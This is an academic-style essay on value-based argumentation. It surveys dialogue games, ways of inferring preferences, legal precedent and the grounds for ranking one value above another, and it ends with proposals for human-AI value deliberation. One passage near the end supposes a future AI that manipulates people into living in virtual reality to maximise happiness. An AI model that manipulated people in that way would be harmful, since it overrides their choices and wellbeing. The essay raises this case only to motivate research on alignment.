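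This is a proof by cases. If life ranks higher, p1 does not defeat l. If property ranks higher, l does not defeat p2, so p2 defeats p1 and l survives. The proponent's final arguments do not form an admissible set by themselves, because none of them attacks "l defeats p2". She wins only because the opponent had to choose one of the two cases.

The proponent can also try the two defences in the opposite order. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's later version, which includes audiences as arguments, the opponent can beat the defence that uses p2 only by ranking life first. The proponent then retracts and plays "life > property", which the opponent can no longer attack.

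The opponent would do better with an argument that life and property cannot be ranked. It would attack both preference arguments, so he could use it against either defence without choosing an ordering, and l would lose. The proof by cases therefore assumes that one of the two values must rank higher, which Kaci and van der Torre questioned in the definition of objective acceptability.

### An argument that needs a ranking

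The game for p1 tests whether p1 is in at least one preferred extension, so the opponent may not play an argument that the proponent's arguments attack.

| Round | Proponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 | "p2 defeats p1" |
| 2 | "p2 is not acceptable" | p2 |
| 3 | "l defeats p2" | "property > life" |
| 4 | "life > property" | backs up and plays "l is not acceptable" |
| 5 | l | "p1 defeats l" |
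| 6 | "life > property" again | no legal move |

Playing p1 no longer prevents the proponent from using l, because in the translated graph p1 attacks only "p1 is not acceptable". But she now has to rank the values, because she needs "life > property" in round 4 to protect l's defeat of p2 and again in round 6 to protect l itself. She ends the game committed to p1, l and "life > property", which are the arguments of the life-first audience. Modgil and Bench-Capon add that the opponent doesn't have to agree with her ranking. A game for p2 would end in the same way, but with property ranked first.

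Because "life > property" covers the whole dispute, the players don't need the separate record that earlier games used to keep such claims consistent. With three or more values, they still need audience arguments to rule out circular rankings.

### An audience for a whole position

People often want to defend several conclusions at once, and Bench-Capon and colleagues designed a game for doing so in 2007. The participant first sorts the arguments into those she wants to accept, those she wants to reject and those she treats as optional. For example, a politician writing a manifesto may want to include arguments for certain policies and leave out any argument for raising taxes, without having ranked equality against enterprise. A *position* contains all the arguments she wants to accept and only those optional ones that help to defend them, and it must be admissible for at least one audience.

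The game has two stages:

1. The players check whether any value ordering makes the desired arguments conflict-free. This may already require some values to rank above others.
2. The opponent names an argument that defeats a member of the set, and the proponent replies by adding an optional argument or ranking two more values. They repeat this until one of them has no legal move.

If the opponent runs out of moves, the proponent has a position, and her value rankings determine an audience that can accept it. If the proponent runs out of moves, no position contains all the arguments she wants, and she has to sort the arguments again.

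Suppose she wants p1, rejects p2 and is willing to accept or reject l. The opponent says that p2 defeats p1. She adds l, which attacks p2, but p1 attacks l, so she can hold both only if life ranks above property. That ranking also ensures that l defeats p2. The opponent has no further attack, so the game ends with the life-first audience. She would have had no defence if she had also rejected l. If she had wanted both p1 and p2, she would have failed in the first stage, because they promote the same value and no ordering can stop the attack between them.

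Modgil and Bench-Capon criticise this game too, because it can still force a player to rank values to defend an argument like l. It also only requires the proponent to do without rejected arguments, so the audience she ends up with may accept some of them.

A stricter task is to find an ordering under which a given set contains everything the audience accepts. Bench-Capon and colleagues use the attacks inside the set to work out which values must rank above which, then check that members of the set defeat every argument outside it. This method ranks life first for {l, p1} and property first for {l, p2}. It finds no ordering for {l} alone because both audiences accept l but each also accepts a second argument. The method is fast because the given set determines whether each argument must be accepted, whereas finding an ordering under which an audience accepts one particular argument is NP-complete.

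### Working back from what someone accepts

The same kind of backward reasoning can recover preferences between arguments. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2024) starts with a set of accepted arguments and computes all the preferences that could explain it. We can apply its three rules to the Paris trip graph, in which a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. Suppose Trevor accepts a and d.

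1. If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one, and no other accepted argument defends it, the accepted one must rank higher. So a ranks above b.
2. If an accepted argument attacks a rejected one that doesn't attack back, the rejected one must not rank higher. So a ranks above c or level with it.
3. If another accepted argument provides a defence, any ranking will do. Because a defends d against c, d can rank above c, below it or level with it.

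This gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 sets of preferences that would explain Trevor's view. Mahesar and colleagues give an example with five arguments in which one extension has twelve explanations and another has four. The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of arguments, so they also provide an approximate method.

Comparing the explanations with those for a different extension makes them more useful. If Trevor had accepted b and d, b would have had to rank above a, but d and c could still have ranked either way. Asking him about d and c would therefore not help to find out why he disagrees with Katie.

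A value ordering still has to be inferred from these preferences. If a promotes only speed and b only comfort, Trevor's preference for a over b suggests that he ranks speed above comfort. But he may have ranked a higher because he trusts the airline's timetable more than the railway's.

In an earlier paper, *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2020) apply the method to the assumptions behind arguments. In their example, Alice asks an online service how to travel between two cities and chooses to go by ground instead of by air. The service infers that she prefers trains to planes, and can later use this to recommend a journey and justify the recommendation. Mahesar et al. suggest that if the companies describe their trains or planes as air-conditioned, the service could also learn that she prefers air-conditioned vehicles.

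That last inference looks wrong. In their formal version of the example, both options include air conditioning, so choosing the train is no evidence that Alice cares about air conditioning. Even her preference for trains is uncertain, since the train may have been cheaper that day. A computed preference would explain the choice, but someone still has to ask Alice whether she holds it.

### Whose ordering counts

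The ordering to look for in a dialogue depends on the dialogue's purpose. In *persuasion*, one person tries to get another to accept something, so the listener's ordering decides whether an argument works. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who can't afford a holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can make do with her old car and ignore the argument for a new one. For Jeremy, who loves cars, the same argument is decisive. A friend who wants Jeremy to come on holiday won't persuade him by pointing out how much Sarah values holidays. The friend has to find an argument that works under Jeremy's ordering, such as that they could visit a famous racing circuit, or argue that he should care less about cars.

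*Deliberation* is different because the parties have to decide together what to do. If Sarah and Jeremy share their savings, neither ordering has priority. They could try to agree on a common ordering to make future decisions easier, but to settle this decision they only need an option that each can accept, perhaps for different reasons.

Bench-Capon and colleagues define *grounds for agreement* for two parties who have each ranked only some of the values. The parties have grounds for agreement about an argument if each can complete their own ranking in a way that accepts it, or if neither can. The completed rankings may differ, so two people who disagree about life and property have grounds for agreement about l. Finding out whether two parties lack such grounds is hard in general, because it requires finding a completed ranking that accepts the argument for one party and showing that the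 other party has none.

The game for l suits persuasion well, since the proponent can win against a listener with either ordering. The game for p1 shows only what a property-first listener would have to change before he could accept p1. Neither game suits deliberation so well, because people deciding together need to know which rankings the others hold, and the opponent may rank property first just to avoid losing.

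### Dialogues in which people dispute preferences

Real arguments also involve questions, concessions and reasons that people give only when asked. Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* (2017) covers persuasion between two parties who can *argue*, ask *why*, *concede* a claim or *prefer*. In a prefer move, a party argues that the claim under attack is stronger than its attacker. The other party can attack that argument or argue for the opposite preference.

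For example, Trevor says the plane will get them to the conference on time because it lands at eight. Katie replies that fog will keep it from landing at eight. When Trevor asks why she expects fog, she says her cousin told her. Trevor can now make a prefer move and argue that the airline's schedule is better evidence than her cousin's word. Katie might answer that her cousin is a meteorologist, whose word should count for more.

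Earlier models took the ranking of arguments as fixed and allowed an attack only if it was strong enough. This is a problem when people give their reasons bit by bit. Katie's claim about the fog might be strong enough on its own but too weak once she has based it on her cousin's word. Her earlier move would then become illegal in retrospect. Some models therefore assume that adding support for a premise never weakens an argument, which excludes the weakest-link principle. Modgil's framework does not need this assumption because preferences are themselves moves. If Trevor had claimed that his evidence was stronger before Katie mentioned her cousin, his claim would stop counting once she had extended her argument, and he could make a new one.

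Modgil defines the winner in two ways:

- *By the arguments*: the premises and rules that the parties have put forward generate arguments in ASPIC+, which form an extended argumentation framework. A premise doesn't count if someone has asked for a reason and its owner has given none. The proponent wins if an extension contains her argument for the original claim.
- *By the moves*: a move is *in* if every reply that attacks it is *out*, and otherwise it is out. The proponent wins if her opening move is in and the arguments that one can build from her successful moves are conflict-free.

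The second definition is easier to apply during a conversation because one can work backwards from the latest replies without building the whole graph. Modgil conjectures that the two definitions agree under preferred semantics if two conditions hold. The opponent may not repeat attacks that the proponent has already answered, and the dialogue must be *logically perfect*, meaning that both parties make every legal move except questions they have already asked in the same line of the dispute.

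The 2017 paper leaves the proof of the conjecture to future work, along with rules for retracting a claim and a version for grounded semantics. If the conjecture is false, someone could make the winning moves for a claim that the arguments do not support. Even if it is true, the conjecture does not cover ordinary conversations, in which people forget to ask questions and miss good replies.

### Does the ordering emerge?

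Bench-Capon and colleagues say that preferences between values result from constructing a position. This is true in the sense that nobody had to enter them beforehand. But the participant has already said which arguments she wants to accept, and the game finds a ranking that lets her accept them. It does not give her a reason to hold that ranking. If she wants to accept p1, the game ranks life first, and if she wants to accept p2, it ranks property first, using the same kind of moves. A politician who has already ruled out tax rises could use the method to find values that justify that decision.

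This also differs slightly from what Searle had in mind. His traveller starts out undecided, whereas the proponent in the game for p1 is sure of p1 from the start and reached it without using the ranking.

The best reply is that convictions about particular cases can be reasons for a ranking. Someone may be much more certain that Hal was right to take the insulin, and that he wronged Carla by taking it, than she is of any general claim about life and property. If only one ordering allows her to hold both convictions, that is a reason to accept it. She can test this reason because the ordering has to apply to other cases too. Bench-Capon and colleagues say that one advantage of using values is that values can require this kind of moral consistency.

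Suppose she accepts l and p1, and so must rank life above property. She then rejects a proposal that the city take over empty second homes in a cold winter, when people will freeze without them, because it infringes the owners' rights. If these are the only arguments, no ordering of the two values fits all her judgements, because rejecting the proposal requires that life not rank above property. She has to change her mind about one of the cases or find a difference between them that the two values leave out. A ranking she had invented to win the argument about Hal would be unlikely to survive many tests like this.

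The reply succeeds, but the ordering is only as well supported as the judgements it has to fit. Someone who is just as certain that Hal must replace the insulin, and that the owners may keep their empty houses, can pass the same test by ranking property first. Choosing between these two people would require a reason that doesn't depend on the cases each started with.

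## Reasons for ranking one value above another, and where they run out

The systems described so far let people attack and defend value orderings, but they don't specify what an argument for an ordering should contain. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Case Law in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, point out that a preference argument has to persuade someone to adopt the preference, not just state it. It might do this by citing a past decision, or by appealing to the idea that nobody should die for being poor. People also appeal to moral principles, to the consequences of adopting an ordering and to general criteria of comparison. Each kind of reason can persuade some people, but each leaves a question open.

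### From an action to a value

In practical disputes, values usually serve as reasons for acting. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an argument scheme in which we should perform an action in the present circumstances because it will bring about new circumstances, which achieve a goal, which promotes a value. They adapted it from two schemes by Douglas Walton, one for actions that are necessary for a goal and one for actions that are sufficient for it. Walton's critical questions include whether there is another way to reach the goal, but his schemes provide no basis for choosing between the two ways. The value provides one because it explains why anyone wants the goal.

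In one of their examples, many British motorists break the speed limit and too many people die on the roads. The government should install speed cameras, because motorists will then slow down and fewer people will die, which promotes life. Most of the seventeen critical questions are about facts and actions, such as whether motorists really would slow down. The others challenge the part that values play:

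- Does the goal promote the stated value?
- Is there another way to promote that value? The government could educate motorists instead.
- Does the action have a side effect that demotes the value?
- Does the action demote another value, promote another one, or rule out an action that would? Cameras intrude on privacy and so demote freedom.
- Is the value a legitimate one?

These questions bring out the values at stake, and the ordering then decides. Suppose that motorists would slow down and that this would save lives. If the government ranks its budget first, then life, then freedom, it should install cameras. If it ranks budget first, then freedom, then life, it should do nothing, because education costs too much and cameras intrude too far. If it ranks freedom first, then life, then budget, it should educate motorists. (Atkinson and Bench-Capon give freedom, budget, life as the ordering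 that favours education, but the cost would then defeat the argument for education too.)

The question about legitimacy comes closest to challenging the ordering. A critic could ask whether a government should care about the thrill of driving fast. In the formal version of the scheme, a value is legitimate if it belongs to V, the set of values that someone drew up when formulating the problem, so a successful challenge removes a value from V. That doesn't help to rank two values that both belong in V, such as life and freedom.

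Someone could add an eighteenth question, why one value outranks another, but it would still be unclear what counts as a good answer.

### A principle that excludes an ordering

Modgil and Bench-Capon take an example from the debate about fox hunting. One side argues that many people enjoy hunting, and the other that it makes animals suffer. In a value-based framework, the result depends on whether an audience ranks human enjoyment above animal welfare. Opponents of hunting can then argue that ranking enjoyment higher is not permissible, because no rational person could promote enjoyment at the expense of animal welfare. In a metalevel framework, where audiences are arguments, this principle attacks every audience that puts enjoyment first.

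The principle rules out eating meat for pleasure when beans would do, and keeping a parrot in a cage for company, as well as fox hunting. Most people who eat meat or keep caged birds seem rational, even if they are wrong. So a defender of hunting can reject the principle by citing these cases, without arguing about foxes.

Supporters of ranking animal welfare above enjoyment could instead defend a narrower principle, that nobody may cause an animal serious suffering just for entertainment. This is much more plausible, but it prohibits only one kind of trade-off between the two values, so it no longer ranks one above the other. A structured argumentation framework can represent the principle as a preference with conditions. The dispute is then about whether those conditions hold, for example whether hunting is only entertainment if it also protects chickens.

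A principle strong enough to settle how two values rank in general is usually about as controversial as the ranking itself. The other side is therefore more likely to accept a weaker principle, which usually covers only some cases.

### Precedent

Lawyers can point to a ranking that a court has already adopted. In *Pierson v Post*, decided in New York in 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson. Judge Tompkins, for the majority, held that pursuing an animal does not give the hunter ownership of it, because the law has to be clear about when a hunter owns his prey. Judge Livingston, dissenting, thought that hunting foxes was useful and that courts should encourage it, so a reasonable prospect of capture should be enough for ownership. As Modgil and Bench-Capon note, later lawyers can cite *Pierson* against anyone who ranks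 socially useful activity above clear law.

Such a citation can be relevant to a dispute with quite different facts. In *Popov v Hayashi*, two baseball fans each claimed a record-breaking home run ball. Popov got his glove to it first, but Hayashi had it after the scuffle that followed. The wild animal cases came up in court. Bench-Capon and Modgil explain their relevance by the values involved, since those cases and the baseball dispute both raised the question of how much a clear test of possession matters.

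A verdict does not show which values the court compared. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble lured ducks to a pond, shot them and sold them for food, until Hickeringill frightened them away with gunfire. Keeble won, but he was both earning his living and on his own land, and scholars disagree about which of these mattered. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner 2013) sets out a theory based on the reading that his living mattered. On this theory, *Keeble* shows that earning a living outweighs not yet having caught the animal, so productive work ranks above avoiding litigation.

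That ranking matters in *Young v Hitchens* (1844). Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed his net around some fish when Hitchens went in through the gap and took them. If productive work ranks higher, Young should win. On the second reading, *Keeble* is about the rights of landowners, so it does not help Young, who was fishing in open water. Both readings fit the verdicts in *Keeble* and *Pierson*. The court found for Hitchens, partly because it thought judges should not decide what counts as unfair competition.

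Even a court that states its ranking may abandon it. In *Furman v Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court in effect struck down the death penalty, and several justices in the majority appealed to human dignity or equal treatment. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, found the arguments against the penalty convincing and would have voted against it as a legislator, but thought that a judge should not. All five justices in the majority had served under Chief Justice Earl Warren, and all four dissenters had joined the court after he retired. Four years later, in *Gregg v Georgia*, the court in effect reinstated the penalty.

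A precedent can still be a good reason for a judge, because people rely on past decisions and courts should treat like cases alike. But these reasons apply whether or not the court ranked the values correctly. Someone with no duty to follow the court, such as a legislator deciding whether to change the law, can accept that the court in *Pierson* put clarity first and still ask whether it should have.

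### The consequences of adopting an ordering

Tompkins justified putting clarity first by arguing that if merely chasing an animal gave hunters a right to sue, there would be endless quarrels and litigation. This is an argument from the consequences of adopting an ordering, and it fits Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme if we treat adopting the ordering as the action. The goal is then fewer lawsuits, and the value is clear law.

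Put this way, the argument looks circular, because it justifies the ordering by the same value that the ordering favours. Livingston could accept the prediction and reply that having fewer foxes matters more than avoiding extra lawsuits. To persuade him, Tompkins would have to show that clarity also serves something Livingston already ranks highly, perhaps by arguing that hunters who are always in court kill few foxes. An argument from consequences can therefore persuade an opponent only by appealing to a value the opponent already holds.

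Showing that it would be good to hold an ordering does not show that the ordering is right. The diner who would sleep better if she cared less about money has a reason to change, but not a reason to think that money matters less. This is less of a problem for courts, because a court that adopts an ordering also makes a public rule and should consider the rule's effects.

Bench-Capon and Modgil combine Tompkins's argument with three others in a framework covering *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* and several later cases about animals. The cases involve five values: clear law, useful activity, economic activity, property rights and judicial restraint (the idea that courts should not make law). These values have 120 complete orderings, and each argument attacks the orderings that contradict it.

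| Argument | Ranking it supports | Orderings it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| M1: economic benefits are tangible and measurable, and mere usefulness is not | economic activity above useful activity | 60 |
| M2: where no specific law protects a right, a lack of clarity leads to constant litigation | clear law above economic activity | 60 |
| M3: where there is specific legislation, courts must apply it | property rights above clear law | 60 |
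| M4: judges must respect the constitutional limits on their powers | judicial restraint above everything else | 96 |

Only one ordering of the five values is consistent with all four partial arguments: judicial restraint, property rights, clear law, economic activity, useful activity. It puts clear law above useful activity, so Pierson wins, as he did in 1805. Nobody had to argue for the whole ordering, because the four arguments together exclude the other 119.

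The result depends heavily on M4. Bench-Capon and Modgil consider another argument, M5, that people should have the same right to the fruits of their labour as to the fruits of their property. If courts can sacrifice clarity to protect property, they should also do so to protect a livelihood, so economic activity should rank above clear law. M5 therefore attacks M2. The reply is that legislation has long protected property but not labour, so judges who extended the protection would be making law. M4 therefore attacks M5, which restores M2 and the original ordering.

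But M4 is open to attack too. Livingston thought it would be very hard if judges, so many centuries after the Roman emperor Justinian, had no right to make a rule of their own. If his objection succeeds, M5 defeats M2, leaving M1, M3 and M5. Under these three, economic activity must rank above both useful activity and clear law, and property rights must rank above clear law. Five orderings of those four values meet these requirements, and judicial restraint can go in any of five places in each, so 25 orderings remain.

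Ranking judicial restraint first also may not settle a case, because judges can disagree about what restraint requires. In *Young*, restraint meant refusing to rule on unfair competition, which helped the man who took the fish. In *Ghen v Rich* (1881), it meant upholding a custom among whalers, which helped the man who had harpooned a whale and lost it.

### A justified criterion

M1 rests on a general criterion, that measurable benefits count for more than unmeasurable ones, rather than on a prediction of what will happen if economic activity ranks higher. *Argumentation with justified preferences* develops this idea in ASPIC+. In the paper, every preference comes from a criterion, and justifying the preference means justifying the criterion. A criterion consists of a set of preferences and a *guard*, a set of conditions that must be justified before anyone may apply those preferences. For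 example, a traveller should choose by safety in a dangerous place but can choose by comfort in a safe one.

The system applies criteria in rounds:

1. It applies the criteria that have no conditions, which the paper calls *absolute*, and works out which conclusions are sceptically justified.
2. It applies every criterion whose conditions are among those conclusions, and works out the conclusions again.
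3. It repeats the second step. Once two successive rounds give the same extensions, further rounds will change nothing.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to carry four boxes to a store. It can carry box 4 together with box 1 or box 2, but no other pair. If it is near the store, it should prefer box 4 to box 3, and once it has chosen box 4, it should prefer box 1 to box 2. In the first round it has three options: boxes 1 and 4, boxes 2 and 4, or box 3 alone. The robot is near the store, so the first criterion applies and eliminates box 3. Both remaining options include box 4, so the second criterion now applies and the robot takes boxes 1 and 4. The preference for box 1 over box 2 is therefore justified by a conclusion reached earlier in the same argument about what to carry.

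A guard specifies when a criterion applies, but doesn't justify the criterion's preferences under those conditions. The robot's designers decided that choosing box 4 is a reason to prefer box 1, because box 1 is nearer, which saves energy. A mountaineer can agree that a place is dangerous but deny that safety should therefore come first. The system can't represent this objection, because the link between the conditions and the preferences is part of the input.

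M1 is vulnerable in the same way. A court can more easily check that a measurable benefit exists, but this doesn't make the benefit more important. Friendship is harder to measure than a fisherman's income, and few people would conclude that it matters less. A defender of M1 would have to explain why judges in particular should prefer what they can measure. One reason might be that they would otherwise decide cases by their own tastes. That is a sensible reply, but it depends on ranking predictable judging above other things.

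### Building arguments from the reasons of the people affected

Perhaps the search for a general ranking is a mistake. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, do without one by starting from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*. On Scanlon's view, an action is permissible if one can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A reason for rejecting a principle has to be:

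- *personal*, so it must concern how the action affects people, not some impersonal good;
- *individual*, so nobody can add up small complaints from many people to make a large one;
- *generic*, so it must be available to anyone in the same position, whatever their particular tastes.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use values to determine which arguments people can make, whereas a value-based framework uses them later, to determine which attacks succeed. Each person assigns a weight to how far a fact promotes or violates each value, and the fact gives that person a moral reason only if the weight reaches a threshold. ASPIC+ rules then combine the reason with plain facts into an argument for or against an action. If two arguments conflict, the one with the weightier reason wins.

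In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and is now talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. It has to decide whether to tell. The threshold is 2, and the weights are:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

1. The smoker's privacy reason reaches the threshold. The information is about the smoker, who has not agreed to share it, so there is an argument against telling, with weight 3.
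2. The partner's privacy reason falls short, so it supports no argument.
3. Both autonomy reasons reach the threshold, but only someone who would receive the information can use one. The partner could make better-informed choices, so there is an argument for telling, with weight 2.
4. The argument against telling is weightier, so the assistant keeps the secret.

Unlike an ordering of values, this can settle a case without anyone deciding whether privacy matters more than autonomy in general. The smoker's privacy can prevail here even though the partner's autonomy might prevail in another case. Each person also speaks only for themselves, so the partner cannot object on the smoker's behalf, and no single audience decides for both. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues think comparing reasons directly is better than accepting only what each person's own framework supports. Suppose a self-driving car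 must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for the car to swerve, and the owner has a weak reason against it. If both had to agree, there might be no justified action.

However, the framework still ranks reasons, now by numerical weight. The assistant would tell if the partner's autonomy had a weight of 4, but at a weight of 3 the two arguments would defeat each other and the grounded extension would contain neither verdict. The verdict therefore depends on whether a weight of 3 means the same for one person as for another. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect system designers to set the weights or infer them from context. They acknowledge that people who set their own weights could manipulate the result, and that they have no precise account of how a reason's weight relates to whether someone could reasonably reject a principle.

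Scanlon's reasons are supposed to be generic, but the weights reflect how strongly one person feels. An unusually secretive smoker gets a stronger reason than an easygoing one in the same position. Using a typical person's weights would fix this, but someone would then have to say how much privacy matters to a typical person compared with autonomy, which is close to the ranking of values that the framework was meant to avoid. Pointing out that 3 is more than 2 also does little to explain to the partner why the smoker's privacy should matter more than being able to decide with full information.

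### The regress

All these proposals raise a similar problem. Someone defending M1 can rank predictable judging above other things, and can then be asked why. *Argumentation with justified preferences* illustrates the problem with the example of a person choosing a house, who may rank size above distance to work. That ranking is itself a preference and also needs a justification. If every justification ranks something above something else, and every ranking needs a justification, the demand for reasons never ends.

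The argument's second premise is doubtful. The judge's reason in Hal's case, that people can replace property but not a life, is not a ranking. It supports putting life first only if being irreplaceable matters more than any opposing consideration Carla's lawyer can raise, but the judge doesn't have to defend that assumption until the lawyer raises one. Similarly, in an extended framework, an unattacked preference argument is justified without further support.

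A ranking needs a further ranking only when someone offers a competing reason. The regress of rankings therefore continues only as long as the dispute does, and many disputes soon stop. But people who really disagree can keep offering competing reasons, so the problem remains for them. A Humean will add that each side's reasons end in a desire. That might explain why a person stops at a certain point, but it does not show that they are right to stop there.

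The obvious response is to keep moving up a level only until the parties agree. In a hierarchical framework, this stopping point corresponds to the highest level. Two arguments that attack each other there may both remain possible, but the level has only one outcome if its attacks form no cycle, as when M4 attacks M5 and nothing attacks M4.

Agreement at the highest level is enough to settle a dispute among the people who agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. A newcomer may disagree, as Livingston did about the powers of judges. In a hierarchical framework, one can add the newcomer's argument to the highest level or to a new level above it. An absolute criterion is more rigid. The paper proves that, if its other conditions hold, no framework can justify a criterion that contradicts an absolute one. An absolute criterion therefore suits a rule that the parties have agreed not to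 discuss, but is a poor way to represent a belief that nobody has questioned yet.

Another response is to let rankings support each other, as beliefs about particular cases and general principles often do. Suppose a judge thinks clarity matters more than useful activity, because judges who weigh usefulness end up making law. The judge also thinks judges should not make law, because people need to know in advance where they stand. An opponent attacks the first view by pointing out how much good hunters do, and the second by pointing out how old the existing rules are. The judge can use each view to explain why the attack on the other fails.

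This has the same structure as the trial in which Gina and Hugo vouch for each other. In an extended framework, the only preferred extension contains both of the judge's views, while the metalevel translation has a second preferred extension in which both are rejected. The translation is right to include it. Mutual support can make a position reasonable to hold, but others don't have to accept it, because rejecting both views is just as consistent.

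A circular justification can also undermine itself. *Argumentation with justified preferences* describes a ranking whose conditions hold only while nobody applies it. Applying the ranking makes its conditions fail, so the ranking lapses. The conditions then hold again and the ranking returns, and the cycle repeats without end. The paper suggests stopping after the second round, which avoids the loop but leaves the reasoner using a ranking that has just lost its justification. Such loops cannot occur under stable semantics.

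People could also accept that more than one ordering survives criticism and look for what the surviving orderings have in common. Each of these orderings is credulously justified, and whatever they all support is sceptically justified. If Livingston defeats M4, 25 orderings remain, but all of them rank property rights and economic activity above clear law. Keeble therefore wins under every one, both as a landowner and as a man earning his living. The 25 orderings give different results in *Pierson*, which depends on clear law and useful activity. Pierson wins under 10 of them and Post under 15.

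The numbers are not a reason to decide for Post, since orderings should not be counted like votes and a different list of values would give different numbers. But they show where more argument would help. The court can decide *Keeble* without further argument, while in *Pierson* it needs a reason that bears on clarity and usefulness, not a complete ordering. If it can't find such a reason, it still has to decide, because either Pierson or Post must get the fox.

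In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls them *on a par*. A small improvement can show that two things are not equal. Suppose Katie finds the train neither better nor worse than the plane. If they were exactly equal, taking five pounds off the plane ticket would make the plane better. If she still finds neither better after the discount, they were not equal. She can still compare them, since a flight with two nights in an airport would clearly be worse than the train.

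In later work, Chang argues that when a person's reasons leave two options on a par, committing to one gives that person a new reason to choose it. If careers in law and music are on a par for someone, for example, committing to music gives her a reason to practise that she did not have before. Applied to value orderings, this means that people can sometimes put one value first by committing to it, rather than discovering that it already comes first.

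Most of the frameworks here cannot distinguish parity from equality or from a missing comparison. In all three cases, neither argument ranks strictly above the other, so both attacks succeed and the choice stays open. A structured framework could represent a court's commitment to clarity as an argument that clarity ranks higher for that court. The premises are that the reasons leave clarity and usefulness on a par and that the court has committed itself to clarity. An opponent can then attack the first premise by offering a new reason for usefulness. If the attack succeeds, the commitment no longer supports the ranking.

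This limits what anyone can settle by commitment. Carla cannot put property above a stranger's life just by committing to that ranking, unless the two are on a par, which few people would accept. But calling two values on a par is also a comparison, and people can disagree about it. Commitment therefore helps only when the parties agree that their reasons favor neither value.

A commitment also binds only those who make it, or those for whom they can decide. If Trevor commits himself to speed and Katie to comfort, each has a reason that the other lacks, and they still disagree about which tickets to buy. Courts are in a better position because they can also commit later judges. This suggests another possible reading of *Pierson*, in which neither Tompkins nor Livingston had the better argument about clarity and usefulness, and the decision itself gave later New York judges a reason to put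 clarity first.

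## Dialogues between people and AI systems about values

Most of the disputes so far have been between people. In *Dialogical Scaffolding*, Modgil proposes that people and AI systems should argue about values together, using formal models of dialogue to keep track of which claims stand. The case for this has five steps:

1. An AI system may achieve the goal it was given in a way that harms people, so it has to take human values into account.
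2. Nobody knows how to write those values down in a form that gives the right answer in every new situation.
3. A common alternative is to let the system learn values by watching people and asking them questions. This assumes that actions reveal values, and that people know enough to settle ethical questions.
4. Both assumptions are doubtful. People do not always behave ethically, and they are often unsure what would be ethical, especially when a technology is new.
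5. People and AI systems should therefore exchange arguments about ethical questions, as people already do among themselves.

Modgil calls this *value deliberation*, in contrast to value learning. One example is a future system that has to maximise happiness. If happiness depends more on brain chemistry than on circumstances, the system might manipulate people into spending more and more of their lives in virtual reality. Past behaviour gives little evidence about whether people should want this, because nobody has yet faced the choice.

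### What choices reveal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a record of what someone did and looks for a way of scoring actions that would make this behaviour the best available. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to values. The paper's program first learns what each value means from examples that compare two courses of action by a single value, such as comfort. It then estimates from an agent's choices how much weight the agent gives each value.

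The weighted scores are added up, as in the example of the trip to Paris, where several lesser values could together outweigh a greater one. Suppose a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city centre and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway, even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to her.

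Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program on simulated agents whose weights they knew. In one simulation, firefighters weigh good professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and the program recovered their weights to within 0.002. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, and some of the learned weights were clearly wrong. For one driver they were:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
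|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

Both sets of weights lead to the same routes, because the faster roads also tend to save fuel. The program therefore predicts this driver's trips perfectly, but wrongly represents the driver as caring about sustainability. If a new kind of car didn't tend to save fuel on faster roads, the two sets of weights could lead to different routes.

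This supports Modgil's first doubt better than the observation that people sometimes behave badly does, because these simulated drivers always act on their values. Real people's values are harder to infer from their behavior. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client in a negotiation because her manager told her to. Someone who saw only this negotiation might conclude that she cares little about honesty.

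The learning program also needs a list of values in advance, and it relies on everyone understanding them in much the same way. Tzeng and Dignum describe a dispute about a polluting factory. One side defends the factory because jobs are good for the community, and the other opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both sides appeal to the same value, so different weights would not explain their disagreement.

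Asking someone for the reasons behind a choice can reveal which value decided it. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, imagine a travel assistant that offers someone a beach resort in Dubai or one in Miami. She picks Miami, but her choice alone doesn't show why. When the assistant asks, she says that Amnesty International has reported unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant can then take her concern about labour practices into account when suggesting other destinations.

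Learning programs can also query agents, but they may be able to use only certain kinds of answer. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) divide a simulated society into groups that give values similar weights. Their program repeatedly queries agents about which of two courses of action they prefer, both overall and by each value. On unseen comparisons, the learned weights matched the agents' overall preferences 97% of the time in a firefighting simulation and 91% in a driving simulation.

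New answers can change both the weights and the groups, so the program can revise what it has learned. But it can't use reasons as input. If an argument convinces a traveller that labour practices matter more than the weather, the program can only detect the change from her next comparisons. It then combines these with her old ones to assign her to a group, although she would no longer stand by the old ones.

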